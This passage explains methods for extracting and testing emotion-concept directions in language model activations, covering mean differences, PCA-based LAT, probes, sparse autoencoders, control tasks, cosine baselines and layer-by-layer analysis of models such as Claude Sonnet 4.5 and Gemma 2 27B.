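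Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a more serious case when looking for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. One dataset has statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". The true statements are also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability the model assigns. A "truth" vector computed from this dataset could therefore be largely a vector for probable text. For the same statements with "not" added, the correlation is −0.63, so using both datasets together cancels much of the difference in probability. Giving every emotion the same story topics cancels differences in topic in a similar way.

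### One emotion against the others

With more than two emotions, a researcher can compare each one with the average of the rest:

vₑ = μₑ − (1/(N − 1)) Σ μₖ

where N is the number of emotions and the sum runs over all emotions k other than e. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used this formula for eight emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues instead subtract the average over all their emotions, including e itself. This only makes the vector shorter, by a factor of (N − 1)/N, and leaves its direction unchanged.

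Whatever all the emotional texts have in common cancels out. A fear vector of this kind therefore contrasts fear with other emotions, and it may indicate little about whether a text is emotional at all. The vector also depends on which other emotions are on the list. If the list contains only happiness and sadness, the sadness vector is the happiness vector with its sign reversed. Adding fifty more words for joy would shift every other vector, including the one for fear, away from joy.

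### Principal components of paired differences

Zou and colleagues mostly use a recipe that needs almost no labels, which they call Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). They place each scenario in a template that begins "Consider the <emotion> in the following scenario:" and ends where the assistant's reply would start. They then take the activation H(s) at the last token, divide the scenarios into pairs, and compute

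D = (H(s₁) − H(s₂)) / |H(s₁) − H(s₂)|

for each pair. Dividing by the length stops a few very different pairs from dominating the result. The direction is the first principal component of these differences, which is the line along which they vary most. According to Zou and colleagues, 5 to 128 pairs are typically enough.

The template names the same emotion for both scenarios in a pair, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of the word itself. In the paper's experiments on utility, leaving out the template greatly reduced accuracy. The vector may therefore reflect how the model prepares to answer a question about fear, which could differ from what happens when it reads a frightening story.

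LAT relies on the concept being the main thing that varies within the pairs. In the four-text example, pairing each happy text with the sad text of similar length gives a difference of (3, 1) both times, so LAT finds the same direction as the difference of averages. But pairing the happy texts with each other and the sad texts with each other gives a difference of (1, 2) both times, so LAT returns a direction for length.

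Zou and colleagues pair scenarios at random by default. They report that this often works well, but acknowledge that pairs that differ only in the concept can give better results. If six emotions were equally common in the dataset, only about 28% of random pairs would contrast fear with another emotion. The rest would contribute only differences unrelated to fear.

A principal component defines a line but not which end is positive, so LAT still needs some labels to determine which end means "more fear". Standard principal component analysis also begins by subtracting the average of the data. If every difference ran from sad to happy, this would remove the shared difference that the researcher is looking for. The version in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this problem by flipping the sign of each difference at random.

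Principal component analysis can pick out something other than the intended concept if that other thing varies more. Marks and Tegmark applied it directly to the activations for true and false statements. In activations at the full stop, the main components separated true statements from false ones. At the last word before it, they sometimes grouped statements by that word instead, so all those ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

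### The weights of a logistic regression

Logistic regression learns a vector w and a number b that give the probability that a text is happy:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and w then serves as the direction. If a straight boundary can separate the groups perfectly and nothing limits the size of the weights, the direction of w approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

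In the example, the closest texts from opposite groups are the sad one at (1, 3) and the happy one at (3, 2). The gap between the groups is widest along the line connecting these two texts, so w = (2, −1). Both happy texts score 4 and both sad texts score −1. With the difference of averages, the scores vary within each group, with 11 and 16 for the happy texts and 1 and 6 for the sad ones.

However, the second entry of w is negative, although the happy texts are longer on average. Within each group, the texts differ by (1, 2), and logistic regression has found the direction along which this variation is zero, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. This is useful for classification, but adding a multiple of (2, −1) to a sad text never gives the happy text of similar length, whereas adding (3, 1) did.

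Marks and Tegmark describe a general weakness of logistic regression. If a model stores truth along one direction and another feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise distinguishes between the direction from one class to the other and the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. The two can differ when the concept is correlated with other features.

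Fitted weights can also be large in directions where the activations hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this for least-squares regression, a close relative of logistic regression that predicts a number instead of a class. Along each principal component of the activations, the fitted weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that component and the target, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of texts, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one component has a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4, and another has a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by chance, and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01.

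Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. The unpenalised direction fitted the years best, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for a penalised one, but changing the activations along it had practically no effect on the model's answers. They measured the fit on the same people they used to find the directions, which favours the unpenalised one.

As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a yes-or-no label, the covariance vector points in the same direction as the difference of averages. So increasing the penalty moves the fitted direction from the one obtained without a penalty toward the difference of averages.

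Sofroniew and colleagues also had trouble with logistic regression. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion openly, hid it, or felt one unrelated to the conversation. On held-out dialogues, it chose the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion. They suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts, so they would have had the same quirks.

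### How Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors

To compute their main emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues compared each emotion with the average over all emotions, then added a step to remove variation unrelated to emotion. They ran the following full procedure at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. For each of 171 emotion words and each of 100 topics, have the model write 12 short stories in which a character feels the emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. This gives 1,200 stories per emotion.
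2. Run each story through the model and average the residual stream activations from the 50th token to the end.
3. Average these story vectors over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, which gives μₑ.
4. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions: vₑ = μₑ − (1/171) Σ μₖ.
5. Run emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and compute the principal components of their activations. Keep the top components p₁, p₂, … that together explain half the variance, and remove them from every emotion vector: ṽₑ = vₑ − Σ (vₑ · pⱼ) pⱼ.

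The stories and neutral transcripts are not public, so other researchers have had to recreate them. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through Google's Gemma 2 27B. He read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. None of them named the emotion, so Claude seems to follow the instruction not to name it far better than the smaller Qwen model did. He also generated 500 neutral dialogues on the same 100 topics.

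Smaller choices can also affect the vectors. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) ran two open models, Gemma and Apertus, on two sets of stories, one written by each model. In both models, emotion vectors from Gemma's stories matched human ratings of arousal much better (correlations of up to 0.45) than those from Apertus's stories (0.21 at most). The researchers used only nine stories per emotion, which may have increased this effect. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that extraction settings and even numerical precision can change the vectors, and cautions against drawing strong conclusions from a single correlation between two studies. In Hollowell's spot check, however, vectors computed at two precisions were almost identical.

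### Removing what neutral text shares

In the four-text example, suppose that neutral texts such as recipes and manuals vary only in length, along p = (0, 1). The fifth step then turns v = (3, 1) into

ṽ = (3, 1) − 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 0)

Suppose a new sad text has the activation (1, 7). The text is much longer than the longer sad text above, but has the same first entry. With the original vector, it scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 10. The happy texts average 13.5 and the sad ones 3.5, so the midpoint is 8.5, and the new text is wrongly classified as happy. With the cleaned vector, it scores 3 × 1 + 0 × 7 = 3, which is below the new midpoint of 6, so it is correctly classified as sad.

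How much this helps depends on the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced fluctuations from token to token, but their qualitative findings held without it. In Hollowell's replication, it removed 18% of the variance of the raw vectors.

Khan and colleagues found a much larger effect in two small Qwen models, where a single component accounted for over 99% of the variance of neutral text at the layers they used. When activations vary that much along one component, even a slight overlap between it and an emotion vector can dominate the score. The researchers measured how often a comment with a given emotion scored higher than one with a different emotion. Averaged over layers and emotions, this rate rose from about 61% to 88% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, where chance is 50%.

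But the cleaned vectors were no better for predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative. In the smaller model, a classifier given the scores for all eight emotions was 88.7% accurate with the original vectors and 88.0% with the cleaned ones. This is probably because a classifier with all eight scores can learn to cancel the unwanted component by itself.

The step assumes that neutral texts don't vary in anything related to emotion. If some of the "neutral" dialogues are friendlier than others, friendliness could be among the top components, and removing it would damage the vectors for love and kindness. (Length could also be a real part of how a model represents some emotion, if happy people simply write more.)

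### Finding features without naming them first

All these recipes start with a concept that the researcher has already chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* starts only with activations, usually from a very large amount of ordinary text. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few parts. Its first half, the encoder, calculates a strength for each of many features:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

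The second half, the decoder, adds up the features in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and b is a fixed starting point. In the standard version, training adjusts all the e's, c's and d's, and b, to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalizes active features, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. There are usually many more features than entries in the activation. This method produced the 13 million features that Olah mentions.

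Two features are enough to represent the four texts. The shorter sad text is at b = (0, 1). Adding the first feature to b, along (3, 1), gives the shorter happy text, and adding the second, along (1, 2), gives the longer sad one. Adding both gives (4, 4), the longer happy text. The autoencoder finds happiness and length without any labels, so somebody still has to read the texts in which the first feature is active and notice that they are happy.

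However, the features don't have to match human concepts. If the autoencoder had room for a third feature, along (4, 3), it could reconstruct the longer happy text with that feature alone. The strengths over all four texts would then add up to 10.4 instead of 10.8, so training would push toward this solution. The new feature would stand for "long and happy", and the happiness feature would be inactive on this text, even though it is happy. In a real model, "dog" could similarly be split among several features for breeds or situations.

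A sparse autoencoder can fail to find any feature for a concept, whereas methods that start with a named concept almost always return a direction. Finding a dog feature is therefore slightly better evidence that the model represents dogs than computing a dog vector, because the feature helped reconstruct activations from texts that nobody had selected for dogs. But someone who searches millions of features may find one that seems to be about dogs by chance, or may judge it by a few examples and miss what else activates it.

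### Any two sets of texts give a vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced concept vectors for image classifiers, notes that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a concept vector. Its procedure therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times, with different random examples for comparison. A concept passes only if its measured effect on the classifier is consistent across these runs.

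Subtracting the average activations of two groups of texts gives a vector even when a coin toss decides the labels, because the averages still differ slightly. If the activations of 1,200 scenarios form a single round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, this vector will sort about 97% of them into their assigned groups, because each scenario contributed to its own group's average. On new scenarios, it will be right half the time.

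## Testing whether a direction tracks meaning and differs from its neighbours

A vector computed from fear stories might respond to fear, to words that are common in such stories, or to anything unpleasant. Researchers check whether it depends on the common words by trying it on texts that convey fear without those words, and whether it responds to unpleasantness in general by comparing it with the vectors for other emotions.

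### Control tasks

A linear probe can separate texts by almost any labels when each text's activation vector has more entries than there are texts. Fitting the probe only requires solving one equation per text, w · h + b = +1 or −1, and b and the entries of w provide more unknowns than there are equations.

The four texts from the last section, with activations (3, 2), (4, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 3), show how quickly this happens. There are 16 ways to give each text one of two labels, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. The other two ways give the shorter happy text and the longer sad text one label, and the remaining two texts the other. If we add a third entry to every activation, equal to 1 for the longer happy text and 0 for the rest, a plane can produce all 16.

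Testing the probe on new texts exposes this kind of fit, but a probe that has memorised a label for each word will also do well on new texts, because they contain words it has already seen. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise labels like this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, with 45 possible labels, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Then they made a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and using that label wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

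On unseen sentences, a linear probe predicted the right part of speech 97.2% of the time and the right random label 71.2% of the time, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, than on its first, but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

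*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The control task is therefore unlike language, and it suits a probe that only memorises words. The objection seems right, and it means that selectivity partly measures how much the control task differs from the real one. Researchers still use selectivity, mostly as a warning sign. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something spurious.

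A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control. For emotions, a similar control could assign each story topic a random emotion. If a probe learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it could have learned the real ones by recognising topics too.

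### Emotions without emotion words

Control tasks don't reveal when a probe relies on words associated with an emotion. A probe that only detects the word "terrified" will be selective and often right about fear. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares such a probe to a depression screener that detects only patients who say "I am depressed", and argues for testing on texts that convey an emotion without using words associated with it.

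Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve user messages that each imply one emotion without naming it. In the message for "desperate", the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In the one for "afraid", somebody is breaking into the user's flat and the phone is almost dead. They took the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and compared it with the twelve emotion vectors. The matching vector generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, which the researchers think reflects the model's tendency to reply with empathy.

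The test has only twelve messages, and some of them strongly hint at the emotion. The angry user wants to scream, the guilty one feels terrible, and the one meant to evoke "loving" feels grateful. A method that used only the words might do fairly well, as Barenholtz's averaged word vectors did on stories written under the same ban on emotion words.

The dose tests are harder to explain that way. Sofroniew and colleagues used templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The readings on the emotion vectors changed with the danger. In a related prompt, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading just before the reply was clearly higher for 8,000 mg. The two versions differ by one digit, and the words around it are cheerful in both, so averaged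 word vectors would barely change. To tell the versions apart, the model has to combine the number with the drug and the unit. (A template in which a larger number is good news, such as money saved, would help rule out that "terrified" simply goes up with large numbers.)

Negation also changes the meaning while leaving the emotional word in place. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed a direction for positive versus negative sentiment in GPT-2 small. The readings for "fail" and "doubt" in "You never fail. Don't doubt it" start negative and turn positive after a few layers. They tried 27 such examples with five ways of computing the direction, and between 78% and 100% of the readings changed sign. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reading for an emotion falls to near zero by the late layers when a user says they are *not*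 feeling it.

To see what the vectors respond to in ordinary text, Hollowell ran Gemma 2 27B on 47,274 documents and took the twenty with the highest readings for each of the 171 emotions. Only 148 of these 3,420 documents contained the word for the emotion, and that word was the token with the highest reading in just 9 of the 148, so the vectors are not keyword detectors.

The emotion vectors' highest readings are often on tokens that mean very little. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the token with the highest reading in the whole collection was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Random directions peaked on low-meaning tokens even more often, so part of the problem comes from how extreme readings behave in general. Hollowell concludes that the vectors reliably find emotional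 passages but often don't show where in the passage the emotion is.

### Transfer to other datasets and languages

If a fear vector depends on the writing habits behind the texts used to compute it, it should do badly on texts from other sources. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, computed vectors for six emotions from scenarios that Zou and colleagues had generated with GPT-4, then applied them to tweets, dialogues and people's descriptions of events in their own lives. They counted a vector as correct on a pair of texts if the text with the right emotion scored higher, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

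On the event descriptions, the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 86 to 97% accurate, depending on the emotion. Their average accuracy was about 93%, and it was the same when the emotion words were masked. Those words do seem to matter in the harder task of distinguishing all six emotions, where a trained probe's best accuracy fell from 81% to 73% with the words masked.

Tweets were the weak point. The scenario vectors got only about 75 to 86% of pairs right across Llama and Gemma-2-9B. Vectors computed from the tweets themselves did no better overall, even though their test reused the same tweets in new pairs. The trouble therefore seems to be with the tweets and not with the transfer. Hashtags supplied the labels automatically, and many of them may be wrong. (All these figures come from the best layer for each emotion, so they are somewhat optimistic.)

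The result also depends on what the model is asked to do. A six-way probe on Llama's activations for the tweets never got above 57% when the model only read the tweet, but reached 81% when the prompt asked which emotion the tweet expressed. In the early layers, the vectors from different datasets had little in common, and in Gemma some pointed in opposite directions. The study covers only six emotions and models of up to 9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether vectors for "exasperated" or "wistful" would transfer as well.

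Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested transfer across languages. They took neutral sentences that had been rewritten to express different emotions and averaged the activations for each emotion. They then did the same for eight datasets written by people, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. (The paper gives the number of languages as five but lists six, including English.) For the same emotion, the averages from the rewritten sentences and the human texts had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was about as high for the other languages as for English.

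Individual texts were much harder to classify. Probes restricted to the subspace of activations found from the rewritten sentences got 39 to 47% of the emotions right, which was above chance but far from reliable.

These results are compatible, because averaging hides the differences between texts. Suppose each fear text's activation is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 2, and that the private parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The cosine between a single text and the shared fear direction is then 1/√5, or about 0.45. In an average over 100 texts, the private parts shrink to a combined length of 2/√100 = 0.2, so two such averages from different datasets have a cosine of 1/1.04, or about 0.96. A cosine above 0.9 between two averages is therefore good evidence of a common direction, but it doesn't show that the direction accounts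 for much of what the model computes about any one text.

Reichman and colleagues also found that the distances between texts transferred less well than the directions. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, an open model, the distances were severely distorted in about half of the layers. They say their claims are about how the directions are organised, not exact distances.

### How to read a cosine

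The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Whether a cosine counts as high or low depends on how the vectors were computed.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports cosines between a language model's representations of eight emotions. The least similar pair, love and betrayal, had a cosine of 0.82, and the cosines among hope, joy and awe were 0.92 to 0.93. These values could be high because the representations share a large component, even if the model clearly distinguishes the emotions. For example, if love is (3, 1) and betrayal is (3, −1), their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The first entry may stand for anything that emotional texts have in common, such as being about people.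 Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Reichman and colleagues' cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 are harder to interpret for the same reason. Their main results don't include the similarity between fear in one dataset and anger in another, which would show how much of the 0.83 to 0.94 is due to the particular emotion.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is about 0.02 when d = 2,304. This baseline can be too low for activations, because they vary far more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation were spread over 100 dimensions, cosines of 0.1 would be typical of vectors with no meaningful relation. A safer baseline is the cosines obtained after shuffling the emotion labels and recomputing the vectors.

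Subtracting the average has a side effect, which is that the vectors now sum to zero. If there are n of them, all of length L, and c is the average cosine over all pairs, then

0 = |v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ|² = nL² + n(n − 1)L²c

and so c = −1/(n − 1). For two emotions this is −1, whatever they are. For six emotions it is −0.2. Somebody who finds a cosine of −0.2 between fear and happiness in a six-emotion study has therefore found nothing, because six completely unrelated emotions would give the same result. For 171 emotions the built-in value is only −0.006. The negative cosines that Sofroniew and colleagues found between emotions such as joy and sadness can't be explained this way.

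Cosines taken directly between vectors from two different models are also meaningless, because the vectors' entries don't correspond. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found cosines near zero between matching emotion vectors in Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL. But a translation between the two spaces, learned from five of the emotions, predicted the sixth with an average cosine of 0.31, while random vectors gave about zero. The emotions were therefore arranged somewhat alike in both models, which the raw cosines did not show.

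### The geometry of 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues chose to divide the emotions into ten groups, using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. The groups have no sharp boundaries. Hollowell repeated the clustering in Gemma with 50 random starting points. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, pairs of runs scored 0.69 on average. The joy, anger and fear groups were stable and matched the ones in Claude, while emotions like "bored" and "embarrassed" changed groups between runs.

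Principal component analysis doesn't require choosing a number of groups. In Claude, the first component accounts for 26% of the variance among the 171 vectors and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and runs from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. (Some figures in the same paper show 27% and 14%.) If the vectors pointed in random directions, each component would account for less than 1%.

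A psychological study published in 1977 includes human ratings of how pleasant (*valence*) and how intense (*arousal*) 45 of the emotions are. The first component correlates with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 words. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.72 in Gemma, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.85, so the two models may not differ.

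Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that simple text embeddings would show a similar structure, and Hollowell tested this with Gemma. He replaced every token in his stories with its fixed embedding and computed emotion vectors from the averages, without using any of the network's layers.

| | Fixed embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Variance in first two components | 23.1%, 14.5% | 26.7%, 13.4% |
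| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Which emotions are neighbours, and how much variance the first two components explain, are nearly the same in the embeddings as in later layers. A plot of these would therefore be poor evidence that the model understands emotions. Valence is partly present in the embeddings and gets stronger in later layers. Arousal is almost absent from the embeddings, so the network has to compute it from context.

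Arousal is also the least stable result. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43, and he does not count arousal as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues had found that the arousal result depends on which model wrote the stories. In open models, the valence axis is much more stable than the arousal result.

The first two components leave 59% of the variance in Claude's vectors unexplained. This remainder may be more than noise, because averaging each vector over 1,200 stories should have cancelled most of the random variation. In Gemma, the third component explains 11.6% of the variance, almost as much as the second. Some of the variance beyond the first two components may reflect differences between emotions that are equally unpleasant and intense, such as guilt and envy. Some may also come from events in the stories, since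 guilty characters have usually done something wrong and grieving ones have usually lost somebody.

Reichman and colleagues interpret the second component in their own data as dominance, or how much control a person has, the third as approach versus avoidance, and only the fourth as arousal. Names like these are easy to find after the fact. Their dominance component has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, so the name "valence" would also fit.

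### Whether fear is more than intense negative sentiment

Before researchers computed vectors for 171 emotions, Tigges and colleagues computed one for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a handful of made-up film reviews. In GPT-2 small, their five methods produced similar directions, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction. A direction computed from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives also gave sensible readings on text from the web. Removing the sentiment direction from a Pythia model eliminated most of its ability to classify real film reviews. If models have such a direction, a "fear" vector might be little more than negative sentiment with some intensity added.

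The pairwise test from Maheswaran and Desarkar gives a way to check. Suppose the fear vector measured only how negative a text is. It would rank fearful texts above happy and surprised ones, but it could only guess between fear and sadness, anger or disgust. If these five emotions are equally common, its accuracy would be

2/5 × 100% + 3/5 × 50% = 70%

If it also measured intensity, it could tell fear from sadness as well, and the figure would rise to 80%. On the event descriptions, the fear vectors from the GPT-4 scenarios scored 95% in Llama and 97% in Gemma. That is too high for sentiment and intensity alone, so the vectors must contain something that separates fear from anger and disgust. On tweets, they scored 78% and 77%. The tweets have no disgust label, and by the same reasoning a vector that measures only negativity would score 75 to 80% on them. The tweet results are therefore no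 evidence that the fear vector is specific to fear.

The part of a representation left after removing sentiment can reflect tone or intended reader rather than a specific emotion. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write good and bad versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the representations of good and bad versions had nearly the same direction for new events as for the events used to compute it, with typical cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But for a single pair of texts, this direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the remainder depended on the tone and the intended reader. Steering Llama along the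 tone part changed the tone of its output but almost always left the sentiment the same.

Frightened and angry people write in different tones, so a vector could separate fear from anger by detecting short, breathless sentences. A more direct test would remove the valence and arousal components from the fear and anger vectors and check whether the remainders still distinguish fearful from angry texts that share a tone and topic.

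There is little sign of finer distinctions within the fear family. In Gemma, the direction for "afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the one for "scared" and 0.933 with the one for "terrified". Hollowell compared the twenty highest-scoring passages for each of sixteen fear words and found that the 320 results contained only 72 different peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared nineteen of their twenty passages. He describes the whole family as behaving like a single detector for racing hearts, at least at the highest scores. The model seems to have a direction for fear that differs from the one for anger, but this evidence doesn't show that it distinguishes sixteen kinds of fear.

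A vector that passes all these tests could still represent something other than fear. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that emotion vectors may capture only part of a richer representation of situations, so the "terrified" vector might respond to danger. The Tylenol prompt fits both readings, since the user is in danger but says they feel great. Texts that contain only fear or only danger would be more informative, such as one about a person who panics at a harmless spider and one about a person who calmly eats a poisonous mushroom.

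## Finding the layers where a concept appears

A model with 40 layers computes 40 activations for every token, and a fear direction can pass all of these tests at one layer and fail them at another. Researchers therefore have to choose a layer. Many papers also report the layer at which emotions "emerge", but that layer depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

### From single words to context

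The design of a transformer suggests a rough order in which information appears across its layers. In "she ate a hot dog", the activation at "dog" starts as the same embedding it would have in a sentence about a spaniel. It can represent food only after an attention head has copied in information from "hot". A dog direction computed in the first few layers would therefore probably respond to hot dogs, while one from the middle layers might not. In the last layers, the output matrix must be able to turn the activation into a prediction of the next token, so the activation may hold more information about that token than about the word "dog".

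Sofroniew and colleagues found roughly this order in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, a user who has been married for ten years writes that "things have been really hard lately" and that the couple are throwing a big anniversary party. A second version has "good" in place of "hard" and is otherwise identical. The researchers compared the readings on the "happy" vector at each layer and token:

1. At "hard" or "good", the readings differ most in the early layers. The two words have different embeddings, so the model needs no context to tell them apart.
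2. The sentence about the party has the same words in both versions. Here the early layers show almost no difference, but the late layers do. The gap is largest at "throwing" and continues at a low level after that.
3. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, the "happy" reading is again much higher in the "good" version.

The activation at "throwing" starts from the same embedding in both cases, so the late-layer difference must come from information that attention heads copied from the earlier sentence.

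Negation works similarly, but the layer at which it takes effect depends on the token. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a user who is feeling an emotion now with one who is *not*. At the emotion word itself, the early layers give similar positive readings in both cases, and the negated reading drops to near zero only by the late layers. At "now", which ends the statement, the early layers already separate the two cases. At the colon before the reply, neither the emotion nor the difference between the cases appears until the later layers.

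The Tylenol prompt follows the same pattern. In early layers, the "terrified" reading shows no clear difference between doses at the digit that sets the dose, and the gap grows in later layers. In another test, two people have different emotions. When a later sentence refers to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" reading is low in early layers and rises in later ones.

Sofroniew and colleagues call representations in the early-middle layers "sensory" because they concern the phrase the model is processing, and those in the middle-late layers "action" because they concern the text it is about to produce. Their evidence comes from a small set of prompts in one model. Anthropic has not said how many layers the model has, so "early" and "late" can't be converted into layer numbers.

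### Several answers for the same model

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of their 171 emotion vectors changes with depth. They made a table of the cosines between all pairs of vectors at each of 14 layers, then computed the cosine between the tables from different layers. A high value means that if joy is close to excitement and far from grief at one layer, it is at the other too. The arrangement was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

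This is consistent with the party example, in which early and late layers behave differently, because the words of the stories alone are enough to place joy near excitement, as Hollowell's test with fixed embeddings showed. In Gemma 2 27B, the cosine table from those embeddings matches the one from layer 31 at 0.88, about as well as the tables from the first twelve layers do.

He then measured several things at all 46 layers:

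| Average over layers | 0–11 | 12–21 | 22–26 | 27–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the cosine table at layer 31 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| First component's correlation with valence | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Second component's correlation with arousal (ignoring its sign before layer 27) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Judging by the first row, most of the structure is present from the start. Valence jumps most at layers 22 to 26, and arousal does not stabilize until layer 27.

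A fourth measure uses the *logit lens*, which multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the output matrix to see which tokens it makes most likely. Hollowell recorded where each emotion's own word ranked among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23. He had defined "readable" as a rank better than 10,000, so the emotions become readable at layer 23. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), tried stricter limits. With a limit of 1,000, the emotions become readable at layer 29, and with a limit of 100, at layer 34.

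The follow-up also covers the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, where the median emotion word is readable at layer 0. It would be wrong to conclude that the largest model represents emotions later than the small ones, since its embeddings already carry some valence. Its early layers may store the emotion word along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. (Google also trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model from scratch, so size may not be the reason for the difference.)

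The usual analysis can miss a concept that is present, as with arousal at layer 26 of the 27B model. The second component's correlation with arousal there has a magnitude of only 0.41 and the opposite sign from the later layers. When Hollowell combined the second and third components, the correlation was 0.71, so the model did represent arousal at that layer, but mostly on a component that the usual analysis ignores.

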